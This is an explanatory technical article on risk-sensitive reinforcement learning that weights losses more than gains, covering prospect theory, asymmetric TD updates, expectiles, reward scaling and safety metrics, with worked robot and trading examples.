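# Risk-sensitive deep reinforcement learning with unequal weights on gains and losses: does it make policies safer?

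## Expected reward, losses and what counts as a safer policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it to train robots, driving software and game-playing programs, often in simulation first. The standard method maximises average reward, so it can favour a policy that does well on most runs and terribly on a few. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes the objective to take account of the spread of outcomes as well as the average. One family of these methods gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, often using a formula from prospect theory, an account of human choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The extra weight on losses is meant to produce policies that crash or go bankrupt less often.

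### What an ordinary agent maximises

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it is in some state (for a delivery robot, its position and speed), takes an action (such as braking or turning left), receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ slightly below one. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s onwards.

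For the best possible policy, the values of neighbouring states fit together in what researchers call the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the maximum, over actions, of the average of [ r + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. Many learning algorithms work by reducing the gap between the two sides. After each step, the algorithm compares its old prediction, V(s), with the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, r + γV(s′). The temporal-difference (TD) error is the second quantity minus the first. The algorithm raises V(s) when the error is positive, meaning that things went better than predicted, and lowers it when the error is negative.

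In a small problem, the agent can keep these values in a table with one entry per state. A robot with a camera has too many possible states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, an adjustable function that maps a description of the state to an estimate of its value or a probability for each action. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the objective. Unlike a table, a network applies what it has learned to states that resemble the ones the agent visited, but its estimates are least reliable where it has few examples. If a crash happens once in ten thousand episodes, the network's estimates around it may be poor whatever objective the designer chose.

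An agent that maximises only expected return is risk-neutral. Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, which always returns 10, or a short one past a staircase, which returns 12 on 99 trips out of 100 and −100 on the trip when the robot falls. The short route averages 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88, so the risk-neutral robot takes it every time and falls about ten times in a thousand deliveries. This is the correct choice for maximising expected return, because falls subtract an average of one point per trip and the quicker journeys add more than that.

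A designer who dislikes the result can simply raise the penalty. At anything above 188 points for a fall, the same risk-neutral robot takes the long route. Alternatively the designer can leave the penalty at 100 and multiply every loss by 2.25, which has exactly the effect of a 225-point penalty. In a case this simple, unequal weighting is just another way of writing down a bigger number for the disaster, and a good deal of the interest in the more elaborate methods lies in whether they achieve anything a better-chosen penalty would not. (Nor does caution always need a special objective: Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, derives it for a risk-neutral agent near an absorbing failure state, a state such as a crash or bankruptcy that ends all further reward.)

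### The value function of prospect theory

The formula that most of these methods borrow comes from a later version of the theory, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, built around changes instead of totals. A person, on this account, judges an outcome x by its distance from a reference point, often the status quo. Whatever lies above the reference point is a gain and whatever lies below it is a loss. With their median estimates filled in, the value of x is

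v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 · |x|^0.88 for a loss

The factor 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, so a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The exponent 0.88 makes each further unit count slightly less than the one before, so the step from 0 to 10 matters more than the step from 100 to 110.

The numbers came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat payment of $25. On most trials, a computer showed a gamble and a series of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. Some problems mixed gains with losses. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student required an equal chance of winning about $202.

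Applied to the robot with the reference point at zero, the formula narrowly changes the decision. The long route scores 10^0.88, or 7.59, and the short one scores 0.99 × 12^0.88 − 0.01 × 2.25 × 100^0.88, or 7.52. If the reference point is instead 10, the reward the robot can have for certain, the long route scores zero. The short route then offers a likely gain of 2 against an unlikely loss of 110 and scores about +0.41, so the robot goes back to the stairs, even though neither λ nor the building has changed. A method that fixes λ but barely specifies the reference point therefore leaves part of its objective undefined.

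A second problem with this value function may matter more for safety. An agent that is timid while ahead can become reckless once it has fallen behind, because the curve bends the other way below the reference point. The agent values a sure loss of 50 at −70.4, which is worse than the −64.7 it assigns to a coin-flip between losing 100 and losing nothing. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in students. The median student treated an even chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of only $42, and all 25 mostly took risks when the probability of a loss was one half or more. Raising λ does not help. As Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, λ cancels when every outcome on offer is a loss, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

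CPT also includes probability weighting, which replaces true probabilities with decision weights, usually inflating rare extreme outcomes. Under the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their data, a 1% chance of a loss carries a weight of about 4%. That is enough to make the robot take the long route under either reference point. But rare prizes are inflated too. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value, so the weighting can favour a long shot as readily as a precaution. Tversky and Kahneman considered their curve a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Most disasters have very small probabilities, which they wrote may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

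None of this counts against the theory as psychology. Tversky and Kahneman offered it as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", meaning that it describes what people do without claiming they ought to do it. An engineer who puts the curve into a robot also assumes that a human bias will be useful there.

Estimates of λ in people vary, and their average is below 2.25. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study mentioned above, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles. It found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, an interval that excludes 2.25. Chen cites this meta-analysis as evidence that λ depends on the range of gains and losses on offer, but the 2021 working paper did not test that range. It tested ten other groups of study characteristics and found no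 single factor that greatly changed λ. Individual experiments support Chen's claim better, and Spektor, Kellen and colleagues (2024) note reports that loss aversion can disappear, and even reverse, with the context of the choice. λ is therefore best treated as a setting to tune when training an agent.

### Where the extra weight can enter

A learning algorithm can weigh losses more heavily in several ways, because several of its quantities can be positive or negative. The simplest is to multiply each negative reward by λ before the agent learns from it. Another is to leave the rewards unchanged and take larger learning steps after a negative TD error than after a positive one. This second method defines losses relative to the agent's own prediction, so a reward of 8 counts as a loss if the agent had predicted 10.

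A designer can also apply the value function to the whole return instead of to each step's reward. The two methods can favour different behaviour. An episode with rewards of +5, −3, +5 and −3 has a return of 4, which is a gain if the reference point is zero. If λ = 2.25 multiplies each negative reward, the same episode scores 10 − 13.5 = −3.5, and an agent that stood still and collected nothing would do better. Whether acting or standing still is safer depends on whether the −3s represent collisions or something the task normally requires, such as burning fuel.

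A fourth possibility leaves rewards and returns unchanged but gives bad episodes more influence on the policy during training. Some systems learn from examples that people have labelled good or bad, rather than from rewards. In these systems, the asymmetry goes into the training loss (here "loss" means the error score that training reduces), so a mistake on a bad example can add more to this score than a mistake on a good one.

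### Measures of safety, and why they disagree

Researchers who call a method safer may be referring to any of several measures. Failure frequency is the share of test episodes that end in a crash, a collision or another outcome defined as failure. Average safety cost is the mean episode total of a tally kept separately from reward, such as one point for each step in contact with an obstacle. A low percentile of return, such as the 5th, is the return that all but the worst 5% of episodes reach. Failures during training happen while the agent is still learning, so tests of the finished policy do not count them.

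Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can be used both to judge a policy and to train one. It is the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, so CVaR at 5% is the mean return of the worst five in every hundred. An agent trained to maximise CVaR works to improve its worst episodes and gets no direct credit for improving good ones.

A cost constraint requires the agent to maximise reward while keeping the expected total of a separately recorded safety cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it with many trivial contacts or a few violent ones.

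The measures can differ widely. In an invented example, two robots each run 1,000 test episodes, and an ordinary episode has a return of 100 and no safety cost. The first robot scrapes a wall in 60 episodes, each with a return of 90 and a safety cost of 1. The second hits the wall at full speed in 10 episodes, each with a return of −400 and a safety cost of 50.

| Measure | Robot that scrapes | Robot that crashes |
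|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 6% | 1% |
| Average safety cost | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 5th percentile of return | 90 | 100 |
| CVaR at 5% | 90 | 0 |
| Average return | 99.4 | 95 |

The crashing robot is six times safer when measured by failure frequency. It also does better on the 5th percentile, because its disasters happen less than one time in twenty and so don't affect that percentile. It does much worse on average cost and CVaR, which both account for severity. In this example the gentler robot also has the higher average return, the risk-neutral criterion, so maximising expected reward does not always favour the dangerous policy.

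Another limitation of percentiles of return and CVaR is that they reflect only what the reward includes. If the reward doesn't penalize collisions, a policy can have excellent returns even in its worst 5% of outcomes and still run into people. Researchers keep separate cost tallies partly for this reason, but these tallies cover only what their designer chose to count.

A policy can do well on all of these measures even if it failed often during training. A method that learns mainly from bad outcomes may crash thousands of times before it reaches a careful final policy. In a simulator those crashes use computing time, but they would break a physical robot, so a less cautious final policy that crashed less during training might be the better choice there.

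A failure rate is hard to interpret without the average return and the experimenters' definition of failure. A robot that never leaves its dock, for example, has no collisions, no safety cost and no accidents in training, but it earns the same low return every time. Some experimenters count running out of time as a failure and others do not, which can determine whether such a robot looks like the safest in the study or the worst.

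## Learning more from bad surprises than from good ones

An agent can become cautious without any change to its rewards if it takes larger learning steps after bad surprises than after good ones. Neuneier and Mihatsch proposed this in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998) and gave a fuller account in 2002. They were thinking of investors, who want high profits but also limited losses, and they tested the idea by computing investment strategies for an artificial stock market.

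Control engineers already had a formula for penalising risk. It replaces the average return with (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of exp(β × return), a quantity called the free energy, in which bad returns dominate when β is negative. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learning from one transition at a time can't easily estimate this quantity. Such an agent can estimate an average by moving its prediction a little towards each new sample, because the samples are right on average, but no single sample gives an estimate of the logarithm of an average that is right on average. Mihatsch and Neuneier avoided the problem by changing the size of the learning step instead of transforming the returns.

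### The update and where it settles

Their rule is easiest to state for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state, instead of one value per state. The TD error after a step is

δ = r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state) − Q(s, a)

Ordinary Q-learning adds αδ to the old estimate, where α is a small learning rate. Mihatsch and Neuneier add a parameter κ between −1 and 1:

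Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 − κ)δ if δ is positive or zero

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + κ)δ if δ is negative

At κ = 0.5, a bad surprise changes the estimate three times as much as a good surprise of the same size. This ratio, (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), serves as the loss-aversion coefficient, so the standard human value of 2.25 corresponds to κ ≈ 0.38.

With small learning steps, the estimate settles where the upward and downward pushes cancel on average:

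(1 − κ) × average of max(δ, 0) = (1 + κ) × average of max(−δ, 0)

At κ = 0, the condition reduces to an average TD error of zero. This is the ordinary Bellman equation, so the agent is risk-neutral. As κ approaches 1, the weight on good surprises approaches zero and the estimate falls towards the worst possible outcome. A negative κ makes the agent seek risk.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. The gamble averages 1.4, so a risk-neutral agent accepts it. Its learned value v under the new rule satisfies

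0.95(1 − κ)(2 − v) = 0.05(1 + κ)(v + 10)

and at κ = 0.5 this gives v ≈ 0.36, well below the sure reward.

| κ | Weight of a bad surprise relative to a good one | Learned value of the gamble | Choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 1.79 | gamble | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.40 | gamble | 1.4 |
| 0.27 | 1.73 | 1.00 | switches here | – |
| 0.38 | 2.25 | 0.73 | sure reward | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.36 | sure reward | 1.0 |
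| 0.9 | 19 | −4.00 | sure reward | 1.0 |

The agent gives up 0.4 per choice on average and in exchange never loses 10. Raising κ past the switching point has no further effect on this decision. (A risk-neutral agent would also switch if the designer raised the penalty from 10 to more than 18.)

The result can also be read as a change in the probabilities. At κ = 0.5, the learned value is an ordinary average in which the bad outcome has a probability of 13.6% instead of 5%. Very small probabilities are nearly tripled at this κ, which may be far too little. If the loss of 10 happens only once in a thousand tries, the gamble's learned value is 1.96, and the agent takes it every time. It won't refuse until κ reaches about 0.98. So a designer needs some idea of how rare the disaster is to choose κ sensibly.

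Setting κ close to 1 isn't a general solution either. As κ approaches 1, the probability of a fall matters less and less, and in the limit a one-in-a-million fall counts as much as a likely one. If every route carries some chance of a fall, a delivery robot would value all the routes nearly equally and have little reason to prefer the safer ones, and it would stay in its dock if it could. At κ = 1 exactly, the agent ignores good surprises, so an estimate that starts too low stays there.

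### What counts as a bad surprise

The agent's own prediction serves as the reference point, so the designer doesn't have to choose one, whereas the prospect-theory formula requires that choice. If every outcome of an action rises by 5, the action's learned value also rises by 5 and the TD errors stay the same. When bad surprises are weighted 2.25 times as heavily as good ones, the robot choosing between the long route and the staircase values the staircase at 9.51 and the long route at 10. It therefore takes the long route, wherever the designer sets zero on the outcome scale. Under the prospect-theory formula, moving the reference point from 0 to 10 made the robot switch back to the stairs.

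The agent also avoids risk when its choices involve only losses. It values a coin flip between losing 100 and losing nothing at −69, so it accepts a sure loss of 50 instead. A cost it can predict exactly, such as the fuel for a trip, causes no surprise and so gets no extra weight.

The rule gives extra weight to any disappointing reward, whether or not it involves danger. Suppose one delivery job earns the agent 30 or 10 points with equal probability, another always earns 18, and nobody gets hurt in either. At κ = 0.5 the agent values the variable job at 15 and chooses the fixed one, giving up 2 points on average to avoid harmless variation. Whether the rule reduces crashes therefore depends on how much of the variation in the agent's rewards comes from crashes.

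### Replacing the two straight lines with a curve

The κ rule multiplies errors by one constant above zero and another below it. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised it by passing the TD error through a utility function u:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[u(δ) − x₀]

Here x₀ is an acceptance level, which Shen and colleagues set to zero in their experiment. The estimate settles where the average of u(δ) equals x₀. If u consists of two straight pieces with slopes 1 − κ and 1 + κ, the update is the same as the original rule. If u is S-shaped, the agent treats large and small surprises differently. Shen and colleagues found that it then also behaves as though it were distorting probabilities, although the algorithm has no separate probability-weighting function.

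This is because the learned value depends on both the curve and the probabilities. In the paper's illustration, an action leads to +1 or −1. The agent's subjective probability of +1 is the probability that would make the ordinary average of the two outcomes equal the value the agent learns.

Whether a curve shrinks or inflates small probabilities matters a good deal for safety. One curve used by Shen and colleagues has the prospect-theory shape. It takes the square root of a positive error, and −1.5 times the square root of the size of a negative one. With this curve, a 5% chance of the bad outcome counts as about 0.6%, so the agent nearly ignores the rare loss. Another of their curves bends the opposite way, squaring the errors and giving negative ones twice the weight, and there the same 5% counts as about 24%. This second curve reproduces the inflation of small probabilities that Tversky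 and Kahneman measured for gains. Shen and colleagues match the first curve to prospect theory's weighting of losses, but Tversky and Kahneman's fitted weights inflate small probabilities of loss as well.

The same thing happens with the human estimates, an exponent of 0.88 and a coefficient of 2.25. When the standard curve with these values is applied to the TD error of the gamble that pays 2 or −10, the learned value is 1.02, just above the sure reward, so the agent gambles. With two straight lines and the same coefficient, the value was 0.73 and the agent played safe. The bend in the curve shrinks one bad surprise of about 11 relative to many small good ones, which is enough to reverse the decision here. The straight lines are therefore better for an engineer who wants fewer disasters.

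Shen and colleagues, however, wanted to model people rather than build a safer machine. Thirty volunteers played an investment game for 80 rounds, investing 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros in a fictional stock three times per round. Each investment also determined which market they faced next. Bold investors followed a path that earned an average of 90 per round, while those who always invested 0 or 1 followed one that lost 9.75. Seventeen volunteers mostly took the best path, six mostly took the worst, and seven had no clear preference.

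The curved rule fitted these choices much better than ordinary Q-learning, by 500 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Applying the curve to the rewards instead of the TD errors improved the score by only 23 points. Most of the fitted curves had the prospect-theory shape. This is decent evidence that people learn unequally from good and bad surprises, but not that agents should copy them, because in this game avoiding variation at each step led to the markets where money was lost.

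### Keeping the curve learnable

An agent needs its estimates to stop moving eventually. Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that theirs do, because the averaged update is a contraction: it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Shen and colleagues extended the guarantee to any increasing utility function whose slope stays within limits. For every pair of different errors x and y, there must be positive constants c and L such that

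c ≤ [u(x) − u(y)] / (x − y) ≤ L

The upper half, called a Lipschitz condition, prevents a tiny error from causing a disproportionate jump. With a square-root curve, an error of 0.0001 produces a push of 0.01, a hundred times larger, and the estimate can keep overshooting its target. The lower half prevents the curve from becoming so flat that a larger error hardly adds to the push. Mihatsch and Neuneier's two straight lines meet the condition whenever κ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The prospect-theory curve fails both halves, because its slope is infinite at the reference point and approaches zero far from it. Shen and colleagues handled such cases by cutting off the curve for very large errors and approximating it near zero.

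Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, found a neater repair. They slide the curve sideways by a small amount ε before raising it to a power, then subtract a constant so that it still passes through zero. With the reference point at zero, their function is

v(δ) = k₊(δ + ε)^ζ₊ − k₊ε^ζ₊ for a positive error

v(δ) = −k₋(−δ + ε)^ζ₋ + k₋ε^ζ₋ for a negative error

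The coefficients k₊ and k₋ weight good and bad surprises, and the exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ control how much the function curves on each side of zero. With an exponent of 0.88 and ε = 0.01, the slope just above zero is k₊ × 1.53 instead of infinite. As ε shrinks, the function approaches the original curve.

The slope still shrinks for very large errors, so the function doesn't fully meet Shen and colleagues' condition. Ratliff and Mazumdar relaxed the condition. They require limits on the slope only within a finite range, and they show that with bounded rewards there is always a range large enough to contain the values the agent is learning. Within that range, Q-learning converges with probability one. They wanted to infer people's attitudes to risk from their behaviour, and used ride-sharing passengers as one example. The change makes the human curve easier to learn, but the curve still gives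 too little weight to rare losses.

All these guarantees also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. But an agent that avoids an action after one bad result may never find out that the result was a fluke, and a larger κ makes the mistake slower to correct. In the version of the gamble that loses 10 only once in a thousand tries, an agent might have learned a value of 2 when the loss occurs. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary agent's estimate falls to 0.8 and needs two good results to rise back above the sure reward of 1. At κ = 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.2 and needs twelve. In both cases the agent now prefers the sure reward, so it can get those good results only through deliberate exploration.

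### Expectiles and deep networks

Statisticians know the quantity that the κ rule learns as an expectile. The mean is the number that minimises the average squared error. An expectile minimises the same thing except that errors on one side count for more. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, writes it for costs, where higher is worse. The τ-expectile of a random cost X is the number q that minimises the average of

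(1 − τ) × max(q − X, 0)² + τ × max(X − q, 0)²

This is the mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the worst case as τ approaches 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives Mihatsch and Neuneier's balance condition with τ = (1 + κ)/2, so κ = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 0.75.

The method suits reinforcement learning well because an expectile minimises an average score, so an agent can approach it one sample at a time, as it does a mean. Expectiles with τ of at least 0.5 are also coherent, a finance term for risk measures that meet a few consistency requirements, such as that the risk of two combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Delage cites a proof that they are the only coherent risk measures that minimise an average score. CVaR is coherent but isn't an expectile, so an agent can't learn it just by weighting the squared error unequally.

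The drawback is that the agent applies the expectile at every step, to the next reward plus an estimate that is already pessimistic. Delage calls the result a dynamic risk measure. It has a Bellman equation and produces consistent plans, but he notes that it can be hard to interpret because it isn't the expectile of the whole return. Suppose the agent is offered the gamble between 2 and −10 a hundred times in a row. At κ = 0.5 it values each gamble at 0.36 and the series at 36, so it always takes the sure reward of 1 and ends with 100. Accepting every gamble would yield 140 on average, and more than 100 in about 94% of series. If the −10 stands for scratched paint, the agent is far too careful. If it stands for a fall that nobody wants even once, refusing makes sense, since a hundred gambles would almost certainly include at least one.

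Moving from a table to a neural network takes little programming. To price and hedge financial contracts, Delage, Saeed Marzban and Jonathan Li adapted a standard deep method that trains a critic network, which estimates the long-run cost of an action, together with an actor network, which chooses actions that the critic rates well. They replaced the critic's squared error with the lopsided one above and left the actor's update unchanged. Delage's convergence theorem covers only tables, and there is no corresponding guarantee for the networks. For tasks that run indefinitely and aim at a good average per step, he reports that the sample-by-sample rule converges in experiments but has not been proved to do so. A second algorithm has been proved to converge, but it requires a simulator and a state that the system can return to from anywhere.

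In *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, Köse and Ruszczyński (2020) used a projected version of the risk-averse Bellman equation, which restricts the approximate values to a limited family of functions. They proved that their temporal difference (TD) methods converge with probability one, and also tried them on a complex transportation problem.

The clearest test of behaviour comes from Delétang and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, who trained deep agents with a smooth relative of the κ rule. They multiply the TD error by

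2 / (1 + exp(−βδ))

When β = 0, the factor is 1 for every error. When β is negative, the factor is larger for bad surprises than for good ones, and the difference grows with the size of the error. At β = −0.8, errors of −1 and +1 have factors of 1.38 and 0.62, about the same as at κ = 0.38, but errors of −0.1 and +0.1 have almost equal factors.

The agents had to cross a small grid to collect a reward of 1 within 25 steps. They lost 1 point for each step in water, and on half of all steps wind pushed them one square in a random direction. Delétang and colleagues trained agents at five values of β from −0.8 to 0.8 and ran the policies 1,000 times. The share of time spent in the water rose steadily with β. Cautious agents took the longest route, far from the water, risk-neutral agents took a middle route, and risk-seeking agents walked along the water's edge. The risk-neutral policy had the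 highest average return. The most cautious agents spent the least time in the water but sometimes failed to reach the goal.

So learning more from bad surprises than from good ones can make a deep agent safer, by a measure that the experimenters counted separately from its return, but with a tradeoff. It is less clear how much credit the learning rule deserves, because the comparison didn't include a risk-neutral agent with a larger penalty for water, which might have taken the same detour.

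The smooth rule's β is also easy to set badly. Delétang and colleagues proved that when the predicted quantity follows a bell curve, the estimate settles at the mean plus β/2 times the variance. This is exactly the free energy, which Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule doesn't reproduce. Rewards that include a rare disaster don't follow a bell curve. For the gamble that pays 2 or −10, the free energy at β = −0.8 is −6.26, but the learned value is about −9.97, almost the worst case. Dividing all the rewards by ten while keeping the same β would make the agent much less risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the rewards affects β and advise finding a good value by experiment.

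### When nothing is random, nothing changes

The method can't add caution in a deterministic environment, where each action in each state always leads to the same reward and the same next state. Once the estimates have settled, the TD error for each action has a single value. That value must be zero, because the weights 1 − κ and 1 + κ are both positive and any other error would keep changing the estimate. The ordinary Bellman equation also requires an error of zero, so the settled estimates and the best policy are the same for every κ between −1 and 1.

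If a robot has perfect motors and trains in a simulator with no disturbances, it will learn the quickest route whether κ is 0 or 0.9, even if that route runs one centimetre from the top of a staircase. The robot never falls, so there is no bad surprise to magnify. The extra weight on losses therefore provides no safety margin if the designer later moves the policy to a real building with a slippery floor.

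The wind was therefore essential to Delétang and colleagues' result. In still air, a learner with exact estimates would have found the same best values at every β. When they switched off the wind after training, the cautious and risk-seeking agents still took different routes, because they had learned their values with the wind on. A designer can use this by adding disturbances to a simulator, but then the policy's safety depends on choosing the right ones, because random pushes teach a robot to keep away from stairs but don't prepare it for a failed brake.

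The argument applies whenever the agent can't predict the outcome from what it observes, even if the environment itself isn't random. A pedestrian behind a parked van may follow a fixed script, but κ still matters if the robot sometimes finds the street empty and sometimes doesn't after the same view. Some learning methods also evaluate the agent's own occasional random actions, which can produce bad surprises near an edge even when the floor is perfectly predictable. Q-learning removes this source of caution because it assumes that the agent will take the best action from the next state onwards. Ignorance of a danger doesn't make an agent cautious either, since an agent that has never seen a crash has no negative error from one, however large κ is.

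### Pessimism from an imperfect network

A deep network complicates this because it rarely fits every state exactly. Suppose the network can't distinguish two states whose true values are 2 and 10, and the agent visits them equally often. Ordinary training gives both a value near 6. At κ = 0.5, the balance point is 4, because shortfalls count three times as much as excesses. Neither state involves any chance, but the network's inability to tell them apart has the same effect as randomness, so the learning rule lowers their shared estimate. The TD update then carries this low estimate back to earlier states.

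This could make a policy safer. If the network can't distinguish a square at the edge of a staircase from the square beside it, a low value for both keeps the robot away from both. Some pessimism may also offset Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values, which comes from picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

But the errors may be largest in a part of the building that the robot has seldom visited, rather than where the danger is, and that part may contain the safe detour. If the network estimates the value of the busy route past the stairs precisely and that of the detour only roughly, the extra weight on bad surprises lowers the detour's estimated value more and can push the robot towards the stairs. Deep agents can also acquire attitudes to risk that nobody chose. In another of Delétang and colleagues' experiments, agents chose repeatedly between a fixed payment and a variable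 one, and even the agent at β = 0 was slightly risk-averse. The researchers attributed its risk aversion to the random actions it took to explore during training.

One way to estimate how much of an agent's caution comes from this source is to make the simulator deterministic and train the same Q-learning network in it at κ = 0 and at κ = 0.5. Exact learning would give both agents the same values, so any difference between their estimates beyond the normal variation between training runs comes from the network or from unfinished training.

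## Making each loss larger in the reward signal

A designer who wants losses to weigh more can leave the learning algorithm alone and change the rewards before they reach the agent. When the environment produces a reward r, the agent receives

r′ = r if r is zero or positive

r′ = λr if r is negative

Liu He (2026) trained a simulated trader this way in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*. The rule can also be written as r′ = r + (λ − 1) × min(0, r), which is the original reward plus an extra penalty for any loss.

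The change takes a few lines of code and works with any learning algorithm, because it alters only the rewards the algorithm receives. If the original rewards are bounded, so are the new ones, and Q-learning in a table still converges under its usual conditions. The prospect-theory curve has an infinite slope at the reference point, but this causes no problem here because the program applies the curve once to each reward and never to the agent's own predictions. The repair that Ratliff and Mazumdar designed is therefore unnecessary. Unlike the rule of Shen and colleagues, the change does not distort probabilities.

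### A risk-neutral agent with a different reward

The resulting agent is still risk-neutral, but with respect to r′ instead of r. With λ = 2.25, it treats a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 as equally bad, since both average −2.25 in r′. It avoids losses more than before, but it is no more averse to a rare disaster than to frequent small losses with the same expected total. With the full prospect-theory curve, it is less averse to the disaster. Ten losses of 1 score −22.5 in total, while a single loss of 10 scores −17.1, so the agent would choose the single large loss.

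If all the negative rewards are safety costs, such as a point for each collision, then with straight lines the agent maximises

average task reward − λ × average safety cost

and λ is simply a penalty weight. Engineers already use such weights without any reference to psychology. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes an actor-critic system that adds β times the predicted safety cost to the error score used to train the actor, although only the cost above a threshold counts. Adjei, Tasfi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Arm Manipulation with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. They started from the objective

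Q_r − λ(Q_c − d)

where Q_r is the predicted reward, Q_c the predicted safety cost and d the cost limit. For a fixed λ, the product λd is a constant that has no influence on which policy is best, so this is the same weighted sum again. (Their λ isn't fixed, because the algorithm adjusts it during training according to how far the cost exceeds the limit.)

The equivalence depends on how the designer combines gains and losses into the reward. Suppose a robot earns 3 points for progress and loses 2 for brushing against a shelf in the same step. The reward for that step is +1, so λ has no effect on the collision penalty. The designer has to multiply the penalty by λ before adding it to the rest of the reward.

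λ also does nothing in a task where every reward is negative, for example −1 per second until the robot arrives and −100 for a fall. Multiplying all of them by 2.25 changes the units but leaves the best policy as it was. This is the same cancellation that Brown, Imai and colleagues noted for gambles that contain only losses.

### An agent that won't set out

The rule enlarges the small penalties of ordinary work as well as the penalties for accidents. Suppose a safe, fully predictable delivery takes three steps, each with a penalty of 1 for battery use, and then earns a reward of 5. The total is 5 − 3 = +2, so an ordinary agent makes the delivery. With λ = 2.25, the total becomes 5 − 6.75 = −1.75, and an agent that can stay at its dock without penalty never sets out. The same happens at any λ above about 1.67, which is lower than the average estimate for people.

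If the designer applies the same function to the total return, the agent accepts the task. The episode ends at +2, a gain, so λ has no effect. With the exponent of 0.88, the score is 1.84, which is still better than the zero for staying at the dock. Lepel and Barakat (2024) derive a training method for this kind of objective in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory*. An agent that weights its TD errors unequally also accepts the task, because it can predict every loss exactly.

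The agent's refusal therefore depends on how often the environment gives rewards. If an engineer changed the simulator to give one reward per delivery instead of one per step, the agent would make the delivery for a single reward of +2, even though the task itself would be the same.

When staying put is also penalized, the extra weight can lead to behavior worse than idleness. Suppose the agent also loses 1 point for each step it waits, while a crash loses 0.5 and ends the episode. An ordinary agent still makes the delivery. An agent with λ = 2.25 crashes at once, because crashing scores −1.125 and the delivery scores −1.75. A larger crash penalty would prevent this, but the designer would have to notice the problem first.

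Ghaemi, Kebriaei and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a milder form of withdrawal in agents that learn together. Agents with higher loss aversion were more likely to isolate themselves. The study combined CPT with an actor-critic algorithm for games on a network, where an agent's outcome depends on its neighbours' combined behaviour.

### Loss-averse traders

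A trading agent's reward is usually the change in its portfolio's value over each day or minute. Prices often fall even in a good market, so a rule that enlarges each loss penalizes the agent for owning any asset.

Liu He tested the rule in a market with no trend. The price began at 100 and changed daily for 200 days by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trader could buy, sell or hold, and learned by tabular Q-learning. The experiment compared λ = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.

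At λ = 1, owning a share in this market earns nothing on average, so no policy is better than another. The average modified reward from a share is −0.40 per day at λ = 2 and −0.80 at λ = 3, so in both cases the best policy is to keep all the money in cash.

Setting λ to 1.5 or 2 brought no consistent improvement over 1, and at 2.5 and 3 cumulative returns fell faster. The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation, swung widely during training at every setting. The study didn't measure drawdowns, the falls from a peak in portfolio value to a later low, so it can't show whether raising λ made large losses rarer.

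Liu He suggests that the loss-averse traders may have become too conservative to trade, or may have taken risks to escape sure losses. Neither explanation fits well. The traders' returns fell, whereas staying in cash would have kept returns near zero. And a reward rule made of two straight lines gives no incentive to gamble when every outcome is a loss.

A likelier cause is that the trader couldn't observe how many shares it owned, because its state was only the current price band. Choosing "hold" is risky only for a trader that owns shares, but the table had a single entry for "hold" whether or not the trader owned any. The runs also appear to have shared one price history. Traders that started with 5 or 10 shares made money, which is luck in a market without a trend. The study is therefore weak evidence about loss aversion in general.

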